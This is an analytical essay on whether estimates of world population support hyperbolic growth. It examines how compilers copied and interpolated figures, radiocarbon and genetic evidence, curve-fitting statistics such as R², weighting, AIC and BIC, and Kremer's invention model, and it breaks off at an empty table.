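Combining estimates from different sources can create apparent events that never happened. Collins (2011), in *World population 500BC*, examined an apparent surge that had led bloggers to wonder about an ancient industrial revolution. The Census Bureau's low series has 100 million people in 500 BCE, 162 million in 400 BCE and 150 million in 200 BCE. Growth between the first two dates is nearly 0.5% a year, a rate the world did not reach again until about 1800. But the middle figure is from Biraben and the other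 two are from McEvedy and Jones, whose own estimates rise gently. Nielsen, who used the Bureau's data, dates the end of the first long hyperbola to 500 BCE, where the series switches from McEvedy and Jones to Biraben.

Estimates of world population since the year 1 are not independent, so their agreement does not show that they are correct. Nielsen treats them as independent and calls the figures "exceptionally good" because they lie within 10% of their average from 400 to 1850, and within about 30% for the year 1. DeLong plotted eight series that nearly coincide and warned that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same." Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their agreement with earlier totals was largely by construction.

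In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) trace the accepted figures for the period after 1650 to the American statistician Walter Willcox, who built on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century work, largely German. Willcox wanted to show that population had grown in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion, and they think this probably made him too ready to accept weak numbers. Alexander Carr-Saunders and Durand modified Willcox's estimates, and United Nations publications endorsed them. Later compilers extended the series back two thousand years or more without weakening the consensus. Caldwell and Schindlmayr consider the figures for Africa before the twentieth century the most suspect, and see little hope of reliable estimates for dates before the eighteenth century.

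Guinnane goes through McEvedy and Jones country by country and finds the same guesses repeated. Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. The growth figure for the years 1 to 1000 is identical for 35% of countries. Rounding adds error. Portugal appears to grow by 39% in the fifteenth century, but given the rounding rules the true increase could be anything from 19% to 58%. Maddison changed 23% of the figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He doubled the estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled the one for the future United States in 1500.

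Copying one country's growth rate to its neighbours affects world totals as well as studies of single countries. The resulting errors all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel when the figures are added together, as many would if eighty compilers had made separate mistakes.

### One guess about the year 1

The estimate used for the year 1 can change the shape of the curve. McEvedy and Jones estimate the population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate is then 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it, so growth speeds up, as a hyperbola requires. If the year 1 figure is instead 300 million, as the United Nations estimated in 1999, growth slows from 0.043% to 0.023% a year.

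Growth accelerated between the two periods if the population in the year 1 was below about 231 million, and slowed down if it was above that. The modern estimates that Taagepera compiled average 214 million, slightly below this threshold, which implies that growth accelerated.

The next table uses each compiler's own figures, because combining one compiler's figure for the year 1 with another's for 1500 may seem unfair when 425 million is the lowest published estimate for 1500. It uses the midpoints of Durand's ranges and keeps 4 million for 10,000 BCE throughout.

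| Compiler | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Biraben | 0.042% | 0.039% |
| Durand | 0.043% | 0.033% |
| United Nations (1999) | 0.043% | 0.034% |

Only McEvedy and Jones's figures, which most later researchers copied, show acceleration. The starting population is also uncertain, with published values between 1 and 10 million. If it is set at 10 million, Biraben's figures also show acceleration, while Durand's and the United Nations' show almost none.

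Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long informal study of premodern growth, concluded that such data could hardly support the claim that growth had been hyperbolic since the start of farming. Commenting on the study, the AI researcher Paul Christiano provisionally accepted that the estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, an error large enough to prevent any inference about growth before or after that date. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, since growth was still faster after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel replied that the figures for most of the world from 1500 to 1800 are also guesses, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain even in that period.

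Christiano is right that there is some acceleration whichever figures are used. The published estimates that make growth before 1500 as fast as possible, 1 million people in 10,000 BCE and 540 million in 1500, give an average of 0.055% a year. Growth from 540 million in 1500 to the lowest published figure for 1900 averages 0.26% a year, nearly five times as much. Kremer similarly notes that estimates for 300,000 BCE may be wrong by a large proportion, but growth was so close to zero that the absolute error in the growth rate is tiny. The figures therefore show that growth was very slow for a very long time and then became much faster, but they are too weak to show whether it rose steadily in between.

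All the compilers agree that the population grew faster after the year 1000 than in the thousand years before. *The lost millennium*, an essay on these datasets, calls the earlier period one of stagnation. In Biraben's estimates, the population was no larger in 1000 than in the year 1, and then grew by 0.12% a year until 1500.

### Assumptions that come back as results

Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately derive, as far as Garfinkel could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's table has 7 million people in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000, which is very nearly a doubling every thousand years. These four figures may therefore reflect one assumption about the doubling time rather than separate estimates.

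A population figure calculated by assuming smooth growth cannot be used to test whether growth was smooth. Suppose a compiler trusts an estimate of 265 million for the year 1000, assumes growth of 0.044% a year before that, and works back to 170 million in the year 1. Filling in the centuries between gives ten points that lie on a straight line on a semi-log plot. An analyst who receives only those points will find an excellent exponential fit. Filling in every decade would give a hundred points and a fit that looks even better, but the data would still contain only the one estimate and the one assumption.

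McEvedy and Jones gave a lower total for the year 1 than an earlier writer had. They defended it by arguing that a number about 100 million below the figure for the year 1000 "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. Guinnane quotes Caldwell and Schindlmayr, who call this a dangerous circularity.

Estimates of past population can also be biased towards accelerating growth. In the draft *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) explains how Deevey reached his totals for the Stone Age. Deevey assumed that both the area people occupied and the number of people per square kilometre had grown, the area steadily for a million years. Multiplying the two produces growth that speeds up, whatever actually happened. Birchenall points out that hunter-gatherers who spread into temperate regions generally lived at lower densities than those in tropical forests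 and grasslands, and that groups often died out before others resettled their land. Deevey later described his treatment as "not very professional".

Kremer addressed the danger that the compilers' estimates reflected an "implicit model" of population growth. He argued that if McEvedy and Jones had a model at all, it was one in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. If they had filled gaps by assuming exponential growth, this would have biased the data against a hyperbolic pattern by making the growth rate look more constant than it was. Kremer added that random errors work in the same direction. An undercount at one date makes the population look small and its later growth look fast, whereas hyperbolic growth predicts that smaller populations grow more slowly.

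This defence holds within a single stretch of interpolated figures but can fail across two, as it does at the year 1. McEvedy and Jones wanted steady growth during the first millennium, so they chose a low figure for that year. This reduced the growth rate before the year 1 and raised it afterwards, creating an acceleration that is absent from the other compilers' figures. The argument about random errors has a similar weakness, because errors that compilers copy from country to country, or that depend on a rounding rule, are not random. Kremer's regression of growth on population also gives a positive relationship when run on the series of Deevey, Clark and Durand, but these too are compilers' estimates.

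### Radiocarbon, genes and Chinese registers

Evidence independent of the compilers would avoid the problem. Archaeologists have dated many samples of charcoal, bone and other remains by radiocarbon dating, a method based on the decay of a form of carbon that living things absorb. The usual approach gives each date a probability distribution over calendar years and adds the distributions for a region. If more people leave more remains, the height of the summed curve follows the population. Researchers then correct for older material lost as deposits decayed or washed away.

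Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used this method to measure long-term population growth over most of the past twelve thousand years. They found a rate of about 0.04% a year, both in societies that were taking up farming and among foragers who were not. At that rate, a population doubles in roughly 1,700 years.

The result agrees well with the averages in the table above, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between them. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growth of 0.04% a year gives 218 million in the year 1. A rate of 0.035% gives 132 million and a rate of 0.045% gives 360 million, and these two figures span almost the whole published range. To show whether growth sped up after the year 1, the radiocarbon record would have to establish the starting population and also the earlier growth rate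 to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

Regional curves look less smooth than this average. Garfinkel found that many show a short, steep rise, which the archaeologists often connect with the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or even a decline. Averaged over a few thousand years, growth in these regions was comparable to the compilations' rates for the years 1 to 1500. If so, growth at such rates began before the year 1. Christiano objected that the steep rises come at different dates in different regions, and that a random process with gradual acceleration would produce similar curves.

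Christiano also doubted whether radiocarbon dates measure population at all during the periods that matter most. People who settle down and start farming build different houses, burn different fuel and throw away different objects, so the amount of datable material per person changes just when the population is thought to be growing. Newberry said the record is too patchy to support a world total over many millennia, and Birchenall said archaeological methods are better at finding population explosions than crashes. Garfinkel put the chance at about one in three that the radiocarbon series contain almost no information about whether premodern growth was hyperbolic.

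Genetic estimates start from living people. Mutations arise more often in large populations, and small populations lose variety through chance and inbreeding. In the simplest model, which Birchenall sets out, genetic diversity H settles at

H = 2μN_e/(1 + 2μN_e)

Here μ is the mutation rate and N_e is the effective population, the size of an idealised group with random mating that would show the same diversity. Given H and μ, we can solve for N_e. Birchenall cites estimates of this kind suggesting that 73% of people lived in Africa before farming began. Newberry cites a 2011 study by Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain, who found that population grew about five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers.

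The effective population is a poor guide to headcounts. It behaves like a harmonic mean over time, which small values dominate. A population that spends equal periods at 10,000, 10,000 and 1 million has a harmonic mean of only about 15,000, despite the hundredfold rise in the last period. Diversity also builds up with the age of a population, and current methods cannot fully separate age from size. Migration and local extinction complicate the estimates further. Newberry concludes that the method is not yet precise enough for questions about world population. The fivefold increase is evidence that growth changed pace when farming began, but it cannot show how the growth rate varied from one millennium to the next.

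China offers the longest run of actual counts, and Guinnane cites the economic historian Kent Deng's argument that McEvedy and Jones neglected usable Chinese sources. Christiano considered the Chinese series the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could provide evidence on its own. The series fluctuates widely. On the figures Kremer quotes from McEvedy and Jones, China had 115 million people in 1200 and 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests. Average growth from the Han register of 2 CE is 0.055% a year if measured to 1200, and half that if measured to 1300.

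The register totals also depend on how well the state kept track of its people. After a rebellion broke out in 755, the number of people on the Tang dynasty's registers fell from about 53 million to about 17 million in nine years. Historians attribute much of that fall to officials losing track of households. In a series like this, it is hard to tell real disasters from failures of record-keeping.

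Garfinkel thought the best-founded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Christiano thought the Chinese figures fitted continuous acceleration well enough when averaged over long periods, with a reasonable allowance for noise. He also expected a hyperbolic model with random shocks to fit these figures better than a series of exponentials, while using fewer parameters.

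## Why different curves fit the same long series

The uncertainty in the premodern estimates matters more because the competing curves lie close together over most of the record. Suppose an exponential and a hyperbola pass through the same two points. Between those points, the curves differ by at most about 6% if population doubles and about 26% if it quadruples. Published figures for the year 1 run from 170 to 400 million, a much wider spread than either.

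### An exponential drawn through two points of a hyperbola

On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line. A hyperbola N = C/τ, where τ is the time left until the singularity, becomes ln N = ln C − ln τ, which bends upwards. An exponential that meets the hyperbola at two dates is therefore a chord on this scale, and it lies above the hyperbola between those dates.

Suppose population grows by a factor R between the two dates. On a hyperbola the time left shrinks by the same factor, so τ runs from R down to 1 if its value at the later date is the unit. The gap between the logarithms of the two curves is

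g = ln τ − (τ − 1)·ln R/(R − 1)

The gap is zero at both ends. It is widest where its slope, 1/τ − ln R/(R − 1), is zero, which happens at τ* = (R − 1)/ln R. Putting that value back gives

largest g = ln τ* − 1 + 1/τ*

For a doubling, τ* is 1.443 and g is 0.060, so the exponential is at most e^0.060 = 1.06 times the hyperbola. For a quadrupling, τ* is 2.164, g is 0.234 and the maximum ratio is 1.26. These results don't depend on C or t_c, so they hold for every hyperbola. For example, a hyperbola with 1 billion people in 1826 and 2 billion in 1926 is furthest from the exponential through the same endpoints in 1882, when the hyperbola gives 1.39 billion and the exponential 1.47 billion.

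A fitted exponential fits better than a chord because it can be slightly too low at the ends and slightly too high in the middle. Lowering the chord by half the largest gap, measured in logarithms, gives the values in the last column.

| Growth in population | Largest gap, exponential through both ends | Largest gap, exponential lowered to split the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6% | 3% |
| 3-fold | 16% | 8% |
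| 4-fold | 26% | 12% |
| 8-fold | 67% | 29% |
| 14-fold | 122% | 49% |

The world's population grew three- to fourfold between the years 1 and 1750, from 214 million to about 771 million on the averages that Taagepera compiled. An exponential and a hyperbola through these two end points differ by at most 22%, or 11% if the error is split. For the year 1000 the hyperbola gives 364 million and the exponential 445 million, while published estimates range from 254 to 345 million. The hyperbola is closer, but neither curve fits a thousand years of almost no growth followed by a rise.

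World population grew about 14-fold from the year 1 to 1960, and no single exponential fits that growth. The remaining dispute is between the hyperbola and other curves whose growth rates also rise, which can lie much closer to the hyperbola than an exponential does.

Curves are even harder to tell apart over short periods. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted an exponential and a power-law singularity to several stretches of data. The power law fitted population clearly better from 1850 to 1965. For 1970 to 2008 they could not tell the two apart, and chose the exponential because it was simpler. Their exponential had an added constant, however, so its percentage growth rate could change over time. A pure exponential cannot reproduce the actual fall in the growth rate, from about 1.9% a year in the 1970s to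 about 1.3% in the 2000s.

Their results for carbon dioxide show the effect of the choice of window more clearly. The two models had practically equal squared errors from 1850 to 1954, and again from 1959 to 2009. Neither period alone revealed the acceleration, but the growth rate in the exponential fit more than doubled between them, from 0.66% to 1.6% a year.

The period chosen also changes the scale exponent B. Hüsler and Sornette put it at about 2 for 1850 to 1965. A free fit by Johansen and Sornette ten years earlier, covering the years 0 to 1998, implied a B of slightly more than 0.5.

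### What a high R² measures

Many papers support a curve by quoting R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For a series that rises smoothly by a factor of 14, nearly any rising curve that ends near the right value has an R² close to 1.

For eight of Taagepera's averages (the years 1, 400, 1000, 1500, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1960), the 1960 equation has an R² of 0.983, even though it is 55% too low for year 1 and 40% too low for year 400. A curve that matches the last five figures exactly but puts the population at zero in the years 1, 400 and 1000 has almost the same R², 0.981.

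*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits a hyperbola with a squared denominator to estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973. The best fit has an R² of 0.9986 and a singularity date of 23 July 2005.

R² also counts each data point as separate evidence, but population estimates are not independent. Figures that a compiler interpolated along one smooth line share that line's errors, so their errors are correlated. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged the problem in passing, remarking that population statistics for past centuries all come from some sort of regression model.

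### Fitting population, its logarithm or its reciprocal

A least-squares fit can minimize squared errors in people (N), in proportions (ln N) or in land per person (1/N), and this choice determines how much weight each century gets. A 10% error in 1960 is 14 times as large in people as a 10% error in the year 1, so its square is about 200 times as large. In logarithms the two errors have equal weight. In reciprocals the error in the year 1 has about 200 times the weight of the error in 1960.

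The table splits up the squared error of the 1960 equation, measured against the same eight averages on each scale.

| Dates | Share of squared error in N | Share in ln N | Share in 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 56% | 69% |
| 400 and 1000 | 10% | 37% | 30% |
| 1500 | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| 1800 and 1900 | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1950 and 1960 | 49% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Minimising the error in N would fit this curve mainly to the twentieth-century figures, while minimising the error in 1/N would fit it almost entirely to three guesses about the year 1000 and earlier. The least reliable figures in the series therefore mostly determine the slope of an unweighted least-squares line on the reciprocal plot.

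A data point has high leverage if it can move a fitted curve a long way. Johansen and Sornette minimised the error in N, and the latest points had much more leverage on their fit than the earliest. They fitted a power law with oscillations around it that quicken towards the singularity, then checked its robustness by refitting it after deleting points from either end of the series. Deleting the first one, two or three points, which removed up to fifteen centuries, moved the singularity date by no more than three years from 2056, whereas deleting the last three, which removed only 28 years, moved it to 2034.

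The fitted date also moved later as more recent data were included: it was 2034 with data up to 1970, 2043 with data up to 1980 or 1990, 2056 with data up to 1998, and 2062 with the 6 billion mark of 1999 added. Johansen and Sornette treated the 1970 result as a significant discrepancy, left it out and quoted 2052 ± 10 for the rest. The shift to later dates is what happens when growth has begun to fall behind the fitted curve, whereas a margin of error suggests scatter about a fixed value.

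The textbook remedy is to weight each point by how precisely it is known. According to Nielsen, the estimates agree to within about 30% for the year 1 and about 1.5% after 1850. In a fit to ln N, a point known to 1.5% gets 400 times the weight of one known to 30%. The true ratio is probably larger, because compilers copied one another and the agreement between them therefore understates the early errors. These weights are correct if the curve is exactly right and the only errors are in the population estimates. However, no simple equation is accurate to 1.5% through two world wars, and a fit with these weights would follow every small modern fluctuation and ignore the first seventeen centuries. A better model adds a second error term for real departures of population from the curve, which limits the weight of any one modern point.

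### One growth rate, many singularity dates

The constants of the hyperbola trade off against each other. If N = K/τ^k, where τ is the time left until the singularity, the growth rate at any date is k/τ. A later singularity with a correspondingly larger exponent therefore gives nearly the same growth rate at the time when the data are most informative.

Johansen and Sornette fixed t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050 because of this problem, but they printed no exponents for those three population fits. The values 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which Yakovenko attributes to the population fits, are the exponents in Johansen and Sornette's table for fits to the logarithm of a world stock-market index, with singularities at 2040, 2050 and 2060. The mistake is easy to make because the table's caption also covers the population graphs and the row for 2060 is misprinted as 2050.

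The population exponents can be calculated from the milestones Johansen and Sornette quote. A curve through 1 billion in 1804 and 6 billion in 1999 needs k = ln 6/ln[(t_c − 1804)/(t_c − 1999)]. That gives 0.90, 1.02 and 1.14 for the three dates, which happen to be close to the stock-market values. The table compares each curve with the milestones in between and with the 8 billion reached in 2022.

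| Year | Actual (billions) | t_c = 2030, k = 0.90 | t_c = 2040, k = 1.02 | t_c = 2050, k = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.20 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.61 | 4.72 |
| 2022 | 8 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

All three curves come within 12% of each of the four intermediate milestones, and all three give a growth rate of 1.3% a year in 1960. By 2022 the highest forecast is 1.7 times the lowest, and all three are far too high. The data determine the ratio k/τ quite well but determine k and τ individually only poorly.

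Changing the curve's starting point also changes the exponents. If the curve has to pass through 300 million in the year 0 and 6 billion in 1999, k becomes 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81 for the same three dates, and B rises above 1.2 in every case. Whether the exponent is "about 1", as defenders of a pure hyperbola hold, therefore depends on a date and a starting point that the fit does not determine.

### Other equations, other futures

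The trade-off is worse when researchers can choose the equation. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, lists replacements proposed to follow the hyperbola before 1960 and bend away from it afterward. They include sums of exponentials or logistic curves, hyperexponential and delayed logistic curves, and an equation by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who put a constant of about 45 years, a human generation, into the denominator so that it never reaches zero.

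Taagepera's own replacement, the "tamed quasi-hyperbolic function", is

N = 3.83 billion / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980 the exponential term is much larger than 1.28, so the logarithm becomes (1980 − t)/22.9 and the formula reduces to a power law with a singularity in 1980. After 1980 the exponential term shrinks towards zero and N levels off at 10.2 billion. The curve stays within 9% of the average estimates from the year 400 onwards, except between 1200 and 1400. It gives 8.0 billion for 2026, against an actual figure of about 8.3 billion.

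Yakovenko smoothed out the same singularity with a different method, borrowed from quantum physics, and also got a good fit from 1700 to 2023. This curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose, rather than levelling off. World population appears to have passed 8.23 billion already, four years before the predicted peak. Taagepera's curve has been more accurate so far, but no one could have chosen between the two using only data from before 2000.

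Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, propose a still more flexible equation, in which the growth rate is e^(KN)/T, where T is a time constant. The growth rate rises with population when K is positive and falls when K is negative. For small KN the equation reduces to exponential, logistic or roughly hyperbolic growth. They fit it separately to several periods and find that K was positive until the 1970s and has been negative since. Over the industrial period their solution agrees fairly well with a "compressed exponential", e^((t/T)^β) with β above 1. That solution goes to infinity, possibly as early as 2053, although the compressed exponential is finite at every date.

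They present the equation's range as its strength, since it can pass from any of these regimes to any other if K varies with time. But a model that could have fitted any smooth history gains little support from fitting this one.

### Charging for extra constants

Adding constants to a model never makes its best fit worse, so a comparison has to charge for them. The two usual charges are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a least-squares fit with p constants to n points, leaving out terms that are the same for every model,

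AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2p

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln n

SSE is the sum of squared errors, and a lower AIC or BIC is better. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the possible values of its constants. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, the one whose BIC is lower by D is about e^(D/2) times as probable as the other. Both formulas assume that the errors are independent, are normally distributed and have the same variance.

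Suppose there are 24 independent points, as many as von Foerster's group collected. The hyperbola has three constants (K, k and t_c), while three exponentials joined end to end have six: a starting level, three growth rates and two dates at which the rate changes. BIC favors the exponentials if their squared error is less than 24^(−3/24) = 0.67 times that of the hyperbola, a reduction of about 33%. AIC favors them if it is less than e^(−6/24) = 0.78 times, a reduction of 22%. If the hyperbola's average error is 7%, as the group reported in 1960, the exponentials' average error must be below 5.7% for BIC to favor them and below 6.2% for AIC. With so few points, statisticians advise a corrected AIC, which raises the required reduction in squared error to about 36%.

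Correlated errors make these modest-looking hurdles misleading. If each point's error has a correlation of 0.5 with its neighbour's, 24 points carry about as much information as 24 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 8 independent ones. The formula is exact only for averages over long series, but it gives the scale of the problem. Interpolation increases the number of points without adding information.

| Points counted as independent | Cut in squared error needed on BIC | Cut needed on AIC |
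|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 53% |
| 24 | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% |

Interpolating the 24 estimates to 100 points adds no information, but it lowers the improvement in fit that BIC requires of a more complex curve from 33% to 13%. Counting the series more honestly, as 8 points, would raise the requirement to 54%.

An analyst who tries twenty possible break dates and keeps the best pair has searched 190 combinations, some of which will fit well by luck. Counting each date as one constant understates this freedom to choose. If each date counted as three constants, BIC with 24 points would require a 60% cut in squared error instead of 33%. The count also leaves out choices made before fitting, as when people try two breaks because they already know about farming and factories.

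The hyperbola's defenders can make the same kind of mistake. Adding oscillations to the power law cut Johansen and Sornette's typical error from 111 million people to 30 million. They regarded only the singularity date, the exponent and the frequency as key variables, because simple equations supply most of the other constants once those three are known. But those other constants are still fitted to the data, so the oscillating formula has seven constants, compared with four for the power law alone. Even after the penalty for the extra constants, its BIC is better by about 41 points on 19 data points, which would normally be overwhelming. But with the published constants it gives about 14 billion people in 2026, compared with about 12 billion for the power law alone. Part of the better fit may have come from modelling the compilers' smoothing of the data.

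In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano objected to reading breaks into the regional curves, partly because of simulations he had run. He had simulated populations whose growth was continuous but noisy, and splicing two unrelated curves produced good-looking fits even though the simulated process had no break. A comment in the same thread defended penalizing extra constants on the grounds that each one needs its own uncertainty, so any particular version of a three-exponential model starts out less probable than a particular version of a simpler one. Another participant found this argument only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of how similar systems grow could easily outweigh it. That objection is fair, since BIC treats the models as equally probable at the start, and someone with good historical reasons to expect a jump in growth need not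 do so.

### Models that are not special cases of each other

Two models are easier to compare when one is a special case of the other. Exponential growth is the scale-exponent equation with B set to 0, so an analyst can estimate B and test whether it differs from 0 by more than chance would explain. A hyperbola and three joined exponentials, however, are non-nested, meaning that no choice of constants turns one exactly into the other.

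A test published by the econometrician Quang Vuong in 1989 deals with this case. For each data point the analyst calculates d, the logarithm of how much more probable the observed figure is under one fitted model than under the other. The test statistic is

V = (sum of the d's)/(s·√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the d's. If the two models are equally close to the truth, V behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, so only values beyond about ±2 count against either. Unlike AIC and BIC, the test can return the answer that the data do not discriminate. It is still vulnerable to correlated errors, which make s√n too small and V too large.

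Simulation avoids some of these problems. The analyst fits the hyperbola, uses it to generate a thousand artificial histories with realistic errors, including correlated ones, and fits both the hyperbola and the three exponentials to each. The analyst then does the same with histories generated from the three exponentials. If the real gap in fit is typical of one set of simulations and rare in the other, the data favour the model that generated the first set. If it is typical of both, the gap can't distinguish the models.

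Out-of-sample tests require less theory because nobody has to choose a penalty for extra constants, which count against a model only if they make its forecasts worse. In the table, a forecaster in 1800 draws an exponential and a hyperbola, each with two constants, through two of Taagepera's averages and extends both curves.

| Averages used | Curve | 1900 (billions) | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
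| Actual | | 1.64 | 2.53 | 3.04 |
| 1750 and 1800 | Hyperbola | 1.68 | 2.77 | 3.19 |
| 1750 and 1800 | Exponential | 1.40 | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| 1500 and 1800 | Hyperbola | 1.45 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 1500 and 1800 | Exponential | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

The hyperbola forecasts better both times, and the version drawn from 1750 is within 5% after 160 years. This is the best statistical case for hyperbolic growth in the series, and a critic who calls the fit an artefact of curvature has to explain it. But compilers estimated the totals for 1750 and 1800 partly by working backwards from later censuses, so the test data had already influenced the data used to make the forecast. The result also reverses when the forecast starts in 1960, with a constant-growth exponential closer at every later decade. A proper test would repeat the exercise from many starting dates, though the acceleration after 1750 happened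 only once, so successful forecasts within it would largely count as a single success.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use the separate estimates for each date and leave out interpolated figures. It would fit every model to the same data on the same scale, with errors that are larger for early dates and correlated between neighbouring ones. Each model would also let population itself deviate from the curve, because plagues and wars change the actual population. The comparison would include curves that accelerate without a singularity and curves with breaks, since beating a single exponential over two thousand years proves very little. It would count every constant and break date as a parameter, and report forecasts for data held back from the fit.

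Published comparisons meet some of these conditions. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) is one of the most explicit. It uses 54 estimates of world output from two million years ago to the present, built largely from population figures, and fits their logarithms so that all periods count equally. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, and the best hyperbola, which had a singularity in 2004, had one of 10%. The sum has eight constants, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. If those average errors behave like root mean squares, BIC favors the exponentials by about 160 points, after the penalty for six extra constants.

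The margin is less impressive than it looks, because an average error of 1.8% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the data. The figure for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two. A fit that close has reproduced the smooth lines that compilers drew between their estimates. Hanson also noted that the remaining errors came mainly from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they are correlated and there are fewer than 54 independent points.

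The data also don't settle the choice between models with breaks. Hanson's second model joins three exponentials with adjustable transitions. Like his four-exponential model, it has eight constants, and its average error of 1.7% is almost the same. In the four-exponential model, industry doubles output every 15 years and has dominated since 1903, whereas in the three-exponential model it doubles output every 6.3 years and becomes dominant only in 2020. The two models' underlying growth rates for the present economy therefore differ by a factor of more than two.

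Hüsler and Sornette's comparison favours the power law for population from 1850 to 1965, but it assesses fit within the sample and includes no competing model with structural breaks. Roodman's model of world output comes closer to treating correlated errors fairly because it builds random shocks into the growth process, though it too takes its early figures from the usual compilations. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* favours the hyperbola for the industrial era after analysing the growth rate instead of the total. In principle, the growth rate distinguishes the curves better. Between the year 1 and 1750, the exponential and the hyperbola never differ by more than 22% in population, but the hyperbola's growth rate rises 3.6-fold while the exponential's stays constant.

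## Tests that relate the growth rate to the size of the population

When the growth rate is plotted against population, exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth a falling line, and hyperbolic growth a rising line through the origin. In 1993, Kremer plotted 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990 and found a line that rises from the origin and levels off at the end. He also derived the line from an economic model and looked for evidence beyond the world population series.

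### From inventions to hyperbolic growth

In the simplest version of the model, output Y depends on technology A, population N and land. Land is fixed, so it can be counted as 1:

Y = A·N^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so extra workers on the same land add to the harvest but reduce each person's share. Income per person is A·N^(α−1).

Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. The simple model makes this adjustment instantaneous, so income always equals ȳ. Solving for N gives the population that the technology can support:

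N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, doubling A raises the population eightfold and leaves everybody as poor as before.

Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same whether ten people or ten million use it, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = gN

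Here g is research productivity per person. Taking logarithms of the population equation and differentiating shows that N grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A, and so

(1/N)(dN/dt) = [g/(1−α)]·N

This is the hyperbolic equation, with 1/C equal to g/(1−α).

Both the Malthusian assumption and the assumption about invention are open to challenge. According to VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, studies of pre-industrial Europe often find that population growth responded to wages, but too weakly to stop wages from rising when technology improved. A fuller version of Kremer's model allows for a slow response, so income gradually rises and eventually lowers fertility. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thought the model overstated the role of innovation before industrialization. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, first a quick-ripening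 rice from Champa in present-day Vietnam and later American plants, and from turning marshes and hillsides into fields. Roodman replied that economists use "technology" to mean anything that gets more output from the same inputs, including institutions. The equation can still hold under that definition, but the idea that each person has a fixed chance of inventing something becomes harder to check.

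Kremer built on Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which also combined Malthusian limits on population with an effect of population on technology. Lee based that effect on Boserup's argument about crowding. Kremer objected that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, whereas incomes and invention rose together. More important here, Lee made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of both, so his solutions are double exponentials with no singularity. Models with similar economic assumptions can therefore differ in whether population becomes infinite in finite time.

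Lee also explained why the effect of population on technology is hard to observe. Extra people lower incomes at first, perhaps for several centuries, before the additional inventions raise them. Even during population swings lasting 500 years, incomes mostly move in the opposite direction. A test therefore needs a very long series, but the longest series are the least reliable.

### The regressions

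Kremer regressed the average growth rate in each period on the population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was practically zero, as the model requires, and R² was 0.92. The reciprocal of the coefficient gives a C of about 191 billion person-years, close to the 200 billion used earlier to illustrate a hyperbola.

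The 1970s and 1980s fall below the line. To measure their effect on the result, Kremer also estimated the scale exponent B instead of fixing it at 1. Weighting each period by its length, he got 1.03 for all 37 periods and 1.22 without the last two. His table gives unweighted estimates of 1.43 for the full sample and 0.91 without the last two periods, but these are almost certainly swapped, because including two decades in which the growth rate stayed level must lower the exponent.

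Rerunning the simple regression on the figures Kremer printed shows how much the result depends on where the series stops.

| Last period ends | Periods | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
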